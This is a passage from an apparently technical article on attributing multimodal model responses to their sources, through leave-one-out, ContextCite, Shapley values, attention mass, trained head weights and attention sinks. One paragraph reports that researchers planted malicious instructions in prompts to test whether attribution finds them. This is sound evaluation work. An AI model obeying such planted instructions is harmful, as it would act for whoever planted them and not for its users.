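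ContextCite hides many sources at once. It draws random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability one half, and records how probable the response is with each subset. It then fits a linear model with one weight per source, as LIME does, except that all subsets count equally. The linear model predicts the logit of the response's probability p, log(p / (1 − p)). The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so most weights become exactly zero.

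The penalty keeps the number of runs low. If only k of d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k · log d. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs sufficed. Across three text datasets and two models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and simple attention and gradient scores. They also hid malicious instructions in the prompt so that they had a known cause to look for. In these tests, ContextCite ranked the malicious instruction first more than 95 percent of the time.

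Yan and colleagues carried both methods over to recordings and images by using their own source units and placeholders. For ContextCite they kept the 32 random subsets and the LASSO fit, but predicted the log-probability directly. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the two methods came out close together:

| | Video | Audio | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount hidden in the test | 20% of the duration | 20% of the duration | 2 of 15 quotes |
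| Lift, leave-one-out | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| Lift, ContextCite | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 |
| Extra passes, leave-one-out | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| Extra passes, ContextCite | 33 | 28 | 33 |

*Results of the replay test on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Lift is in nats per token, and passes are averages per question.*

These two methods have an advantage in the replay test because they are built from the same hiding operation and target as the test. Yan and colleagues therefore treat them as a practical upper bound for methods that need less computation.

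Leave-one-out needs 16 to 41 extra passes per question, and each pass covers the whole input. The pump example has 81 units, so leave-one-out would process its 13,000 tokens 81 times, or about a million tokens. ContextCite would process about 420,000. One set of passes covers all three sentences, since each sentence's probability can be read separately. Reading attention during generation needs no extra passes and recovers much of the same lift on this model, as the next section explains.

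### Two sources for one fact

Suppose a video contains a spoken statement of a pump's pressure limit and an on-screen caption with the same number, and the model repeats that number in its answer. Hiding either the speech or the caption alone doesn't lower the answer's log-probability, because the other source still gives the number. Hiding both lowers it by 1.2 nats per token. Leave-one-out hides only one source at a time, so it gives both a score of 0, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

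*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of language-model agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent changes nothing, so every leave-one-out score is zero. A fair division would give each agent and its clone equal shares of the credit.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is such a division. Imagine adding the sources one at a time to an input in which all of them are hidden. Each source gets credit for the improvement at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the gain in log-probability from revealing the set S, the value of source i among n sources is

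φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In the example, if the speech joins first, it gets 1.2 and the caption gets 0. In the other order, the caption gets 1.2 and the speech gets 0. The average is 0.6 for each.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee based SHAP, a family of methods for attributing predictions to input features, on the Shapley value. The Shapley value is appealing because, as *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains, it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Three of these axioms are that the scores must add up to the total effect, sources that always contribute equally must get equal scores, and a source that never contributes must get zero.

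But a single score per source can't show how the sources work together. Compare the example with two other cases in which hiding both sources costs 1.2:

| How the sources relate | Hide speech | Hide caption | Hide both | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Each adds its own part | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
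| The answer needs both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

*Three invented cases with the same total effect, in nats per token.*

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, but the leave-one-out scores differ. Shapley values are the better choice for sharing out credit. The leave-one-out score is better for checking whether the answer would stay the same without the caption, and 0 is the correct score in that case.

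Exact Shapley values also take too much computation for long inputs. The 81 units of the pump example have 2⁸¹ subsets, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) considers exact calculation feasible only for a few documents. It also notes that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, so redundancy is common in text too. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to a sample of subsets. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite, which weights the subsets equally, found more influential sources than Kernel SHAP did, especially with few runs.

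Without the LASSO penalty and with enough random subsets, ContextCite would also get this case right, giving each of the two redundant sources a weight of 0.6 on the log-probability. More copies make the effect harder to detect. The rattle lasts for 18 seconds, from second 22 to the end. Suppose that any one of these seconds is enough for sentence 2, and that hiding all of them lowers its log-probability by 1.2. Each second's Shapley value is then 1.2/18, or about 0.07. A random subset hides all 18 only once in 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) draws, so ContextCite's 32 runs would almost certainly miss the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that their linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information.

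Hiding a random half of the video raised Qwen2.5-Omni's loss by only 0.016 nats per token, about a tenth of the increase for audio. Yan and colleagues attribute the small effects on video to redundancy between neighbouring seconds, which is probably one reason.

The results from hiding more of the video are consistent with this. When the test hid half of the video instead of a tenth, the lift rose from 0.014 to 0.020 for leave-one-out's choices and from 0.013 to 0.031 for ContextCite's. Leave-one-out never measures what happens when several similar seconds are hidden together, whereas ContextCite hides about half of the units in every run.

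The effects could also be small because the model barely uses the video. The videos came with multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer from the wording and its general knowledge. Hiding the entire video would help separate this explanation from redundancy. The drop should be large if redundancy is the cause and small if the model barely uses the video.

A practical remedy is to hide longer stretches. Silencing everything from second 22 onward would show the rattle's effect in a single run, but not which second mattered. Hiding a longer stretch wouldn't help with the speech and the caption, because they are in different modalities. A later section covers Shapley values for whole modalities, which can be calculated exactly because there are so few modalities.

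### Curves for image regions

For images, researchers usually compare attribution methods across all budgets with two curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for classifiers. For the deletion curve, the experimenter starts with the full image, removes pixels from highest score to lowest, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion curve, the experimenter starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for deletion and a blurred starting image for insertion, because of the problems with false evidence described above.

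RISE, an attribution method by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers the image with many random masks and records the class probability for each. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a pixel's score is essentially the mean prediction when that pixel is included. RISE draws the masks on a coarse grid, enlarges them smoothly and shifts them at random to keep them from acting like noise.

The two curves can rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion from a black canvas starts far from any natural image. In that paper's tests, finer maps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. In the replay test, lift uses one point on a deletion curve, and keep gain uses one point on an insertion curve. Both compare that point with the result for random units, a control that the area under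 a curve doesn't include.

EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, searches for an ordering that does well on both. It first divides the image into about 64 regions of similar colour. For a set of regions S and the chosen output tokens, it computes two scores:

insight(S) = Σₜ P(yₜ | only S visible)

necessity(S) = Σₜ [ 1 − P(yₜ | everything except S visible) ]

The insight score measures whether S is sufficient for the output, and the necessity score measures whether removing S degrades the output. EAGLE sums the two scores. It starts with no regions selected and at each step adds the region that gives the highest total, which requires 2,080 evaluations for 64 regions. The change in the total at each step determines the score of the region added.

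Both scores are useful when two regions show the same object. Adding the first region raises the insight score, because one view of the object is enough. Adding the second leaves the insight score unchanged but raises the necessity score, because no view remains outside S. If the two regions are exact duplicates, they get the same credit. With three or more copies, those added between the first and the last would get none.

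Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE beats the best earlier methods on image captions by 20.0 percent for insertion and 13.4 percent for deletion, averaged over three models. For questions about images, they report gains of 20.6 and 8.1 percent. These pairs aren't directly comparable, because the caption figures match the results for whole sentences, while the question figures match only those for "sensitive" tokens, whose scores change clearly when the whole image is masked. For whole answers to the questions, the average gains are about 5 and 3 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to answers relying more on reasoning and language patterns than on the image.

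The search also optimises nearly the same quantities that the curves measure. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the insight score alone gave an insertion area of 0.698 and a deletion area of 0.525. The necessity score alone gave 0.618 and 0.461, so each score mainly helped the curve it resembles. Together, the two scores gave 0.701 and 0.460, compared with 0.561 and 0.507 for the best earlier methods. EAGLE therefore has the same kind of advantage on its test that leave-one-out has on the replay test. Chen and colleagues suggest that it indicates an upper bound for attribution.

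## Can attention show which source was used when one second of video fills hundreds of tokens?

While the model writes an answer, its attention heads assign a weight to every input position. Reading these weights takes no extra runs, whereas leave-one-out needs 81 for the pump example. But attention gives one number per position, and source units differ in size. A second of the pump video has 299 positions and the manual passage has about 60, so the ranking depends on how the weights within each unit are combined.

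Suppose that, for one generated token, each of 300 positions in a second of video gets a weight of 0.001. A text passage of ten tokens gets 0.08 on one token and 0.04 spread over the other nine. The remaining weight falls elsewhere, for instance on the question. Three simple readings of these weights disagree:

| Reading | Second of video | Text passage | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (highest single weight) | 0.001 | 0.08 | passage |
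| Mean per token | 0.001 | 0.012 | passage |
| Attention mass (sum) | 0.30 | 0.12 | video |

*Three readings of the same attention weights.*

The passage's peak attention is 80 times the video's and its mean attention is 12 times the video's, but the video's attention mass is 2.5 times the passage's.

One reason to prefer mass is that a head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors vᵢ. If the 300 picture tokens show a still scene and have nearly the same vector v, together they add about 0.30 · v to the output, as would a single token with vector v and a weight of 0.30. The peak is 0.001 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, although the head's output is nearly the same.

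This argument weakens when the vectors within a unit differ. If half of the picture tokens contributed v and the other half −v, they would cancel, and the picture would make no net contribution despite a mass of 0.30. The peak can also be more useful when the model copies a number or a name, because a single text token may then contain all the relevant information.

### From votes to sums

The October 2026 version of OmniTrace uses mass. For each generated token t, it averages the attention on position i over all heads in the last third of the layers, which in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is about 250 of the 784 heads. With Āₜ(i) as this average, the score of a source unit for a sentence is

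score = Σₜ Σᵢ Āₜ(i)

where t runs over the sentence's tokens and i over the unit's positions. If second 22 of the soundtrack gets 0.01 of the attention at each of the ten tokens in sentence 2, its score is 0.10. Units compete only with others of their own modality, a rule that the next section discusses.

Yan and colleagues chose mass after a development study on 1,000 questions about videos. They compared readings by their AUROC, the probability that a second labelled as relevant ranks above one that isn't. Mass scored 0.60, while votes based on peaks scored between 0.50 and 0.52, hardly better than guessing. When they looked for the peak over the whole prompt, it fell on the text of the question about 98 percent of the time, which left almost no votes for the video.

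An AUROC of 0.60 is still low, since an irrelevant second ranks above a relevant one in about four out of ten comparisons. The values also come from the 655 questions that the model answered correctly, so they don't show how well mass works on wrong answers, where a user might need attribution most.

The first version of the method used votes. It assigned each generated token to one source unit and then counted which units had won the most tokens in a sentence. The two versions of the paper disagree about how a unit won a token. In the first version, the formula adds up the attention within each unit and picks the unit with the highest sum:

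winner(t) = the unit with the largest Σᵢ aₜ(i)

Here aₜ(i) is the attention from token t to position i. The later version describes the older variant differently, as picking the position with the highest weight and attributing the token to the unit that contains it. In the example above, the original formula picks the video, while the highest-weight rule picks the passage. The poor result for peak votes is therefore evidence against the highest-weight rule, but not clearly against the formula as first published.

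Even with the published formula, voting discards information. Suppose that at each of the ten tokens of sentence 2, second 22 of the soundtrack gets a mass of 0.020 and second 23 gets 0.019. Second 22 then gets all ten votes and second 23 gets none. The current score would give them 0.20 and 0.19, which better describes a rattle that continues through both seconds.

Votes were also noisy, so the first version filtered them before it selected sources for a sentence:

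- Nouns, names and numbers counted for more than function words.
- A vote counted for more when the winning unit had a large share of the attention.
- A unit gained from winning several tokens in a row.
- Units with too small a share of the votes dropped out.

Yan and colleagues removed these filters one at a time and compared the selected sources with labels from other AI models. A later section examines those labels. They measured agreement by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected sources that were right) and recall (the share of right sources that were selected). For images, F1 fell from 76.59 to about 20 whichever filter they removed. For text, it stayed between 70.85 and 76.69, and it rose by a point when they removed the weighting of word types.

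The detailed results cast doubt on Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the filters are essential for images because visual signals are sparse and fragile. Removing the confidence weighting, the bonus for runs and the minimum share each gave the same precision, recall and F1 for images to two decimal places, which is unlikely for filters that work so differently. The minimum share only excludes units, so removing it should rarely lower recall, yet recall fell from 75.12 to 18.85. Some other difference between the full experiment and the reduced ones probably caused much of the drop. Either way, a method whose image scores can collapse after one small change would be hard to carry over to a new model.

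The first version also depended on how the experimenter divided speech. To test summaries of meetings, which averaged about five minutes, Yan and colleagues used a speech recogniser to cut the recordings into timestamped segments. With the recogniser Paraformer, Qwen2.5-Omni reached an F1 of 83.12 over one-second bins. Without segmentation, the result was far worse. This would be a problem for the pump, because its rattle contains no words for a speech recogniser to detect. The current version's one-second units work for any sound, although they can split a sentence.

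The choice of layers also mattered. The first version compared averaging attention over all layers with averaging over only the last one. On Qwen2.5-Omni, using all layers gave a higher F1 for images in summaries (76.59 compared with 51.82) but a lower F1 for questions about images (56.60 compared with 65.44). On MiniCPM-o 4.5, the last layer did better on audio summaries and worse on audio questions. Neither choice was best throughout, which suggests that the layers with useful attention vary with the model and the task.

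### How much of the effect mass finds

Agreement with labels can't establish that the model used a source. The first version included one check closer to this question. On 200 multiple-choice questions about images, Yan and colleagues found that the answer option with the most votes was the one the model had chosen in 93.84 percent of cases. However, a model that names an option in its answer would be expected to attend to that option's text. The check shows that attention can be used to find what the model is copying, but not which part of the image led to the choice.

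The replay test from the previous section is more informative, because it hides the selected units. On audio questions with a fifth of the recording hidden, mass had a lift of 0.077 nats per token on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, or 77 percent of the lift from leave-one-out. The share was higher for the other kinds of input on this model, up to 96 percent.

A method can recover nearly all of leave-one-out's lift on video and still identify seconds that barely affect the response, because that lift was tiny.

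More importantly, the range of 77 to 96 percent holds for one model at one budget (the amount of input hidden). Yan and colleagues also ran the replay test on MiniCPM-o 4.5 and on Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger model, and varied the budget. On MiniCPM with text and images, mass recovered only 23 percent of leave-one-out's lift. Someone who had tested the method on Qwen2.5-Omni and then switched models would have got much worse attributions and could not have known it from the scores.

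The low share came from averaging all the heads equally. When Yan and colleagues used trained weights for the heads instead, the share on the same MiniCPM inputs rose from 23 to 96 percent. The attention weights had contained most of the needed information, but the plain average mixed it with attention from heads that were of little use for attribution.

### Learning which heads to read

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) explains how to train such weights for text. In one example, a model is given a report on an American football game and asked how long a kicker's shortest field goal was. It answers 21 yards and adds that the three goals measured 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to exactly these three numbers in the report. Two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated words, but a plain average weights all three heads equally.

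Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient θ. For each source, it adds up a head's attention over the source's tokens, averages this over the tokens of the target sentence, and calls the result m. The score of the source is then

score = Σₕ θₕ · mₕ

where h runs over every head in every layer. OmniTrace's plain score is a special case, apart from a constant factor, in which heads in the last third of the layers share one coefficient and all other heads have zero. The coefficients in AT2 can also be negative, so attention from a particular head can count as a sign that the source didn't support the output.

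The training data come from hiding sources:

1. Take an example with a prompt and a finished response.
2. Hide a random half of the source tokens by blocking all attention to them, and record how probable the response remains.
3. Repeat this 32 times with different random halves.
4. Do the same for 2,000 examples.
5. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible sources correlate as closely as possible with the response's probability, after a logit transformation.

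ContextCite has to fit a new linear model for every response because its coefficients are specific to particular sources. AT2 assigns its coefficients to attention heads instead, so a user can train them once and apply them to new prompts.

Training AT2 takes 64,000 runs of the model. For inputs like the pump example, leave-one-out needs 81 runs per answer, so it would use as many runs as training after about 790 answers. ContextCite needs 32 runs per answer, so it would reach that total after 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 needs little computation per answer. Many systems use fast attention software that doesn't store the attention weights, but AT2 can recompute the ones it needs from the model's internal states. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took less than half the time of one forward pass.

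Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three sets of questions with supporting documents. It consistently beat average attention and a gradient score, and roughly matched fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each response. These results held on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on the task at hand.

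The same researchers also tested AT2 on a use that doesn't depend on scoring ablations. They used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require two passages out of several, most of them irrelevant. When they removed the passages AT2 ranked lower and had the model answer again, its answers improved more than when they used average attention or a linear model fitted to 32 ablations. This improvement would be hard to explain if AT2's scores reflected only a quirk of how ablations hide sources.

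#### Image regions

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. Its method, vStream, attributes each step of a model's written-out reasoning to regions of the image while the model is still generating. It first groups neighbouring image tokens with similar content into regions, usually between 16 and 128 of them. Like AT2, it then trains one coefficient per attention head. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random maskings each and took about 4.5 hours on one graphics card.

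Unlike AT2 and OmniTrace, vStream averages attention over the tokens in a region instead of summing it. A large background region therefore gets no advantage from its size, but if the model draws a little from each of many tokens, the mean doesn't reflect the total.

Kang and colleagues hid the five highest-ranked regions and measured the fall in log-probability. They also calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of hiding regions. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task, the results were:

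| Method | LDS | Fall after hiding top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

*Image attribution in the tests by Kang and colleagues.*

Subtracting the random result, as in the lift, leaves an effect of 0.19 for average attention and 0.90 for vStream. The plain average therefore has about a fifth of the effect of trained coefficients, a gap similar in size to the one on MiniCPM. However, the 0.40 for average attention comes from the mean over a region's tokens, so it doesn't show how well attention mass would have done.

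Random scores have an LDS of 0.31, although random rankings should have a correlation near zero. This is probably because the scores are between 0 and 1, so hiding more regions at once raises the predicted effect, and it usually raises the actual effect too. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the values themselves, and average attention is only 0.09 better than random scores.

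AT2 and vStream have an advantage in these tests because the tests use the same hiding operation as their training. Unlike the placeholders in the replay test, this operation doesn't remove what the vision encoder has already passed from an image region to its neighbours, because it only blocks attention to the region's own tokens.

It is less clear how well the coefficients transfer to new material for images than for text. When Kang and colleagues trained vStream only on mathematical images, its LDS was 0.72 on similar images and 0.54 on documents. Training on documents raised the document score to 0.70, and training on a mixture of all five categories raised it to 0.74. Coefficients meant for pictures, speech and machine noise would probably need to be trained on all three.

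*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) reads attention from a few heads that are good at retrieving sources from long documents, including heads that connect text with images. It fits no coefficients, and the paper calls it training-free, but choosing the heads and score thresholds requires a small set of questions and answers with labelled sources. On the same underlying model, it outperformed a range of prompting strategies in a fraction of the time. Part of this lead may come from the benchmark, whose documents often contain near-duplicate images. Only one image is labelled as correct, and the competing methods often got no credit because they picked its near-duplicate.

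According to the paper, heads could be scored without labels, but a head's attention can correlate with the right source even if the model doesn't use that head to retrieve it. This is a reason to train on ablations, as AT2 does, even though it takes many more runs.

### Can a high weight mean nothing?

Researchers have disagreed for years about using attention as an explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights considerably without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better.

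The finding about changed weights is less surprising when the input is redundant. If seconds 23 and 24 of the soundtrack contain the same rattle, moving attention from one to the other hardly changes the head's output. This makes the score of each second somewhat arbitrary, though their total isn't. A user can avoid much of the problem by reporting the whole stretch from second 22 onward.

A more basic objection is that attention weights determine how much of each vector vᵢ goes into the output but contain no information about the vector itself. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.02 and a vector of length 2. Attention mass would rank the first position higher because its weight is five times as large, but it contributes only 0.01 to the head's output, while the second contributes 0.04.

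Trained coefficients help with only part of this. If the vectors in one head generally have little effect on the output, training can give that head a small coefficient. But the coefficient is the same for every position the head attends to, so it can't correct for differences between the vectors at those positions. That would require including the vectors in the score, which none of the mass-based or trained scores described here does.

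#### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention even though the model doesn't appear to use them. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave a model a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked it to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. They averaged attention over all layers and heads and summed it over each part of the prompt. In one example with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a single formatting token at the start of the prompt took about 0.3 of the attention at each step.

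Blocking all attention to this token throughout the response raised the share of correctly named fruits from 64.9 to 71.1 percent, and from 64.8 to 67.0 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A ranking by attention mass that included this token would have put a useless source near the top.

OmniTrace leaves formatting tokens out of its list of sources, so this sink can't be chosen as one. But sinks also occur among picture and audio tokens, which are harder to exclude. As the first section described, Jung and colleagues found that such tokens can hold information from the other modality. A high weight on a picture token may then reflect real use, but a user who takes it as evidence from the picture could be wrong about where the information came from.

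Gupta and colleagues correct for sinks by subtracting the average attention that each part of the prompt gets across all steps and examples. A token that always gets 0.3 then scores close to zero. They take this as a sign that the token has little impact, but a useful source would also score close to zero if the model attended to it equally at every step of every answer, as it might with the pump manual. The blocking experiment is much better evidence that the token doesn't matter.

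Their experiments also provide some of the best support for mass. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the summed attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit. Blocking the image at this moment, including for the tokens in between, reduced the share of correctly named fruits from 64.9 to 15.0 percent. Blocking it during the introductory words "the fruit in the image is" did not lower it. Changes in mass during the response therefore indicated when the model relied on the image.

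In another task, a caption contradicted the image about where two objects were, and the model had to describe both versions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right in 21.3 percent of cases and attended mostly to the caption even when describing the image. Gupta and colleagues increased attention to whichever source was being described, at the first word of its spatial relation, which raised the share of cases with both right to 49.8 percent. Increasing attention to the image throughout lowered it to 8.6 percent. So attention weights do influence what the model writes, at least when an experimenter changes them by a factor of about 11.

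These tests treat each image or block of text as a whole, so they don't show which patches of the image the model used when it wrote "strawberry", or which second of a video it would have used. Attention can also lag behind the output. In the fruit task, attention to the image was still high one step after "strawberry", because the model was then processing that word as its latest input. Scores for single tokens could therefore wrongly attribute a full stop after the word to the image. Adding up attention over the whole sentence reduces this problem, since the extra attention usually falls within the same sentence.

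### Large units

A unit with more positions can receive more total attention. Yan and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.51 between a unit's length and its attention mass. When they divided each unit's mass by its length, the correlation became −0.60. Dividing by length therefore replaces a bias toward long units with a slightly stronger bias toward short ones.

An idealised case shows why. Suppose a picture token has an attention weight of 0.01, and someone doubles the image's width and height so that four identical tokens take its place. Since attention weights have to add up to one, the four together get

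4 · 0.01 / (1 + 3 · 0.01) ≈ 0.039

The mass has nearly quadrupled, although the image shows nothing new. This correctly reflects a change in the model, which has become more responsive to the image: the head's output now contains almost four times as much of this token's content. Dividing by length would miss that change, because the mean per token has stayed almost the same at 0.0097.

Attention mass can correlate with size without being biased, because longer passages often contain more evidence and hiding them may do more harm. To tell whether 0.51 is too high, one would compare it with the correlation between a unit's size and the drop from hiding it. If the drop correlated less with size than attention mass does, some correction would be justified, though probably a weaker one than dividing by the full length.

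The problem largely disappears for recordings when every unit has the same duration. Each second of the pump video has the same number of positions, so dividing by length would scale all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Size matters more when comparing text passages of different lengths, images of different resolutions, or sources in different modalities.

Even if all units are the same length, the choice of length can change which part of the video ranks highest. For example, if four consecutive seconds have attention masses of 0.05, 0, 0.03 and 0.03, the first second ranks highest. If we merge them into pairs, the first pair has 0.05 and the second has 0.06, so the top unit no longer contains the top second, even though the model and its attention haven't changed.

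This also happens in practice. When Yan and colleagues merged neighbouring units, the parts of the video selected before and after merging overlapped by only 0.60 in one comparison and 0.50 in another. A steady shot probably makes such changes more likely, because many seconds have similar masses and small differences decide their order. For a video like the pump's, it makes sense to compute the ranking with several unit lengths and trust mainly the stretches that rank near the top each time.

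## Can scores for text, images and sound be ranked on one scale?

Comparing one second of a video with another is relatively easy because both have the same number and kind of tokens. Ranking a second of video against a word or a photograph is harder because their scores may not mean the same thing.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly counted two dogs in an image to answer a multiple-choice question. They used two earlier methods to rank image patches and text tokens in a single list. IFR traces how tokens contribute to later internal states layer by layer, and FlashTrace also follows influence back through the model's written reasoning. Neither method ranked any image patch in its top ten, and much of the list was option letters, punctuation and words from the question. Their own method, VTRACE, ranked seven image patches in the top ten.

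High scores for text aren't always a mistake, even for a question about counting dogs, where a ranking without patches looks wrong. If the response ends with the letter of an option, removing that letter from the prompt may well make the response less probable. The ranking is wrong only if removing the patches would lower the response's probability more than removing the text tokens ranked above them.

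### Why punctuation can outrank a picture

One possible cause is a component that all vectors of a modality share. Some methods, including VTRACE, score a token by how well the vector it contributes lines up with the total update at the target position. If all text vectors have a large component in common, and this component points in the same direction as the update, it raises the score of every text token.

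For example, suppose the shared component gives every text token a score of 0.9 and every image patch 0.1. Each token's own content then adds 0.3 for the word "dogs" and for a patch showing a dog's head, and subtracts 0.1 for a comma. The totals are 1.2 for the word, 0.8 for the comma and 0.4 for the patch, so the comma outranks the dog's head. Without the shared component, the word and the patch would tie at 0.3 and the comma would come last.

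Vector length could have a similar effect. If two vectors receive equal attention and point in the same direction, one that is twice as long gets twice the score. Different encoders produce the vectors for text, images and sound, so the typical lengths of these vectors may differ.

Token counts also affect the comparison. An image's content is spread over hundreds of tokens, so each one may get a low score even if the image as a whole has a large effect.

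The best evidence concerns token counts. Yan and colleagues studied documents whose sources mixed text passages and images. Images made up 74 percent of the source tokens, received 47 percent of the attention mass, and accounted for 47 to 48 percent of the measured effect of hiding sources. The average image token therefore received less than a third as much attention as the average text token, but images as a whole received attention roughly in proportion to their effect.

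They also compared several ways of ranking the sources, which they call quotes:

| Ranking | Correlation between score and quote size | Images among top-ranked quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.51 | 59% |
| Mean attention per token | −0.60 | 11% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.09 | 48% |
| ContextCite | 0.14 | 52% |
| Trained head weights | 0.08 | 52% |
| Human marks | 0.25 | 67% |

*Rankings of passages and images on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from Yan and colleagues.*

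These figures suggest that the correlation of 0.51 between attention mass and size is too high. The effect of hiding one quote at a time (leave-one-out) hardly grows with the quote's size, so attention mass favours large quotes. It also ranks an image first somewhat more often than leave-one-out does. But the mean per token is off by much more in the opposite direction, ranking an image first only 11 percent of the time.

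The evidence for a shared component is weaker. VTRACE subtracts the average vector of each modality, a step called centring. Without this step, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) rose from 0.187 to 0.200 when Yuan and colleagues ranked image and text tokens together, and from 0.327 to 0.340 when they ranked patches only against other patches. The increase was the same in both cases, so centring seems to help with ranking in general, and these results give little reason to think that a shared component causes much of the imbalance between modalities.

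None of the steps that Yuan and colleagues removed isolates the effect of vector size, so its role remains unclear. When they counted only direct contributions, the image received 0.7 percent of the credit for an answer. Including indirect paths through intermediate tokens, which the next section explains, raised its share to 8.5 percent.

### Ranking tokens or ranking units

Yuan and colleagues rank single tokens and find that text displaces images from the ranking, while Yan and colleagues rank whole passages and images and find that images get about half of the attention. These results can both be true because the ranking depends on the unit being scored. In the earlier attention example, every token of the text passage outranks every video token, but the second of video as a whole outranks the whole passage.

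The two groups also rank different candidates. Yuan and colleagues include the question and its answer options, whereas OmniTrace excludes the question, so an option letter can never take an image's place in its ranking. This difference probably matters a great deal, because attention nearly always peaked on the question in Yan and colleagues' development study.

Ranking whole units and leaving the question out of the ranking can therefore avoid much of the imbalance. A user who wants to know which part of an image mattered can then rank its patches against one another. Single tokens need a common scale only when patches and words must appear in the same list.

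Ranking whole units still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The close match between 47 percent of attention and 47 to 48 percent of effect comes from averaging over many questions on one model. The two shares can still differ widely on individual questions, and we can't assume that they match for sound.

### Competition within a modality

OmniTrace avoids comparing scores across modalities when it selects sources for a sentence. It labels a unit as a source if the unit's score is at least 1.5 times the mean score of the other units in the same modality. In the pump example, it compares the score for each second of sound with the mean for the other 39 seconds, not with scores for the pictures or the manual.

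Suppose second 22 of the soundtrack has a score of 0.10 for sentence 2, and the other seconds average 0.02. The ratio is 5, so the method labels second 22 as a source. Doubling every audio score would not change the ratio, so differences in scale between modalities don't affect the rule.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, the rule selected an average of 3.1 of the 15 quotes in a document, 2.6 units of an audio recording and 4.0 seconds of a video. Yan and colleagues ran the replay test on these units and measured a lift of 0.364 nats per token for documents, 0.079 for audio and 0.006 for video. Yet 98 percent of the video responses received at least one label. These figures come from different datasets, but they show that a label on a second of video can mean much less than a label on a passage.

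Even if a model almost ignores the picture, some seconds of it will usually score well above the average second, so the rule will still label them. The label identifies the best candidates within a modality but doesn't show that the modality affected the output.

The rule can also miss evidence that lasts a long time. Suppose the rattle lasted for 28 of the 40 seconds, with the same score in each, and every other second scored zero. For any second with the rattle, the other 39 would average 27/39, or 0.69, of its score. The ratio would be 1.44, so no second would get a label, even though the rattle received all of the attention on the soundtrack. This may be one reason why 14 percent of the audio responses had no labelled source.

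A modality with a single unit is another difficult case. The manual is the only text passage in the pump example, so there are no other passages to compare it with. Deciding whether to cite it would require a different test.

The threshold of 1.5 is only partly tuned. It gave the best agreement with human-marked quotes on 200 development questions about documents. Audio and video had no usable labels for this purpose, so Yan and colleagues compared thresholds by the effect of hiding the selected units and found none that was reliably better. They used the same value on MiniCPM-o 4.5 without checking it.

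A fixed threshold for each modality can determine whether to cite a single unit, such as one image. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, some of which included a photograph. Its method, ClinTrace, treats the photograph as one block and cites it if a sentence's average attention to the block exceeds a threshold for images. On 257 conversations with photographs, its image citations reached an F1 of 82.29 with one model and 80.53 with another, compared with 66.19 and 62.10 when the models cited sources themselves. The labels used for scoring came from another AI model. Each conversation had only one image, so the task was to decide whether to cite it. The threshold also depends on how much attention a model normally gives to images, so a new model or image size may require a new threshold.

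### Calibration with Shapley values

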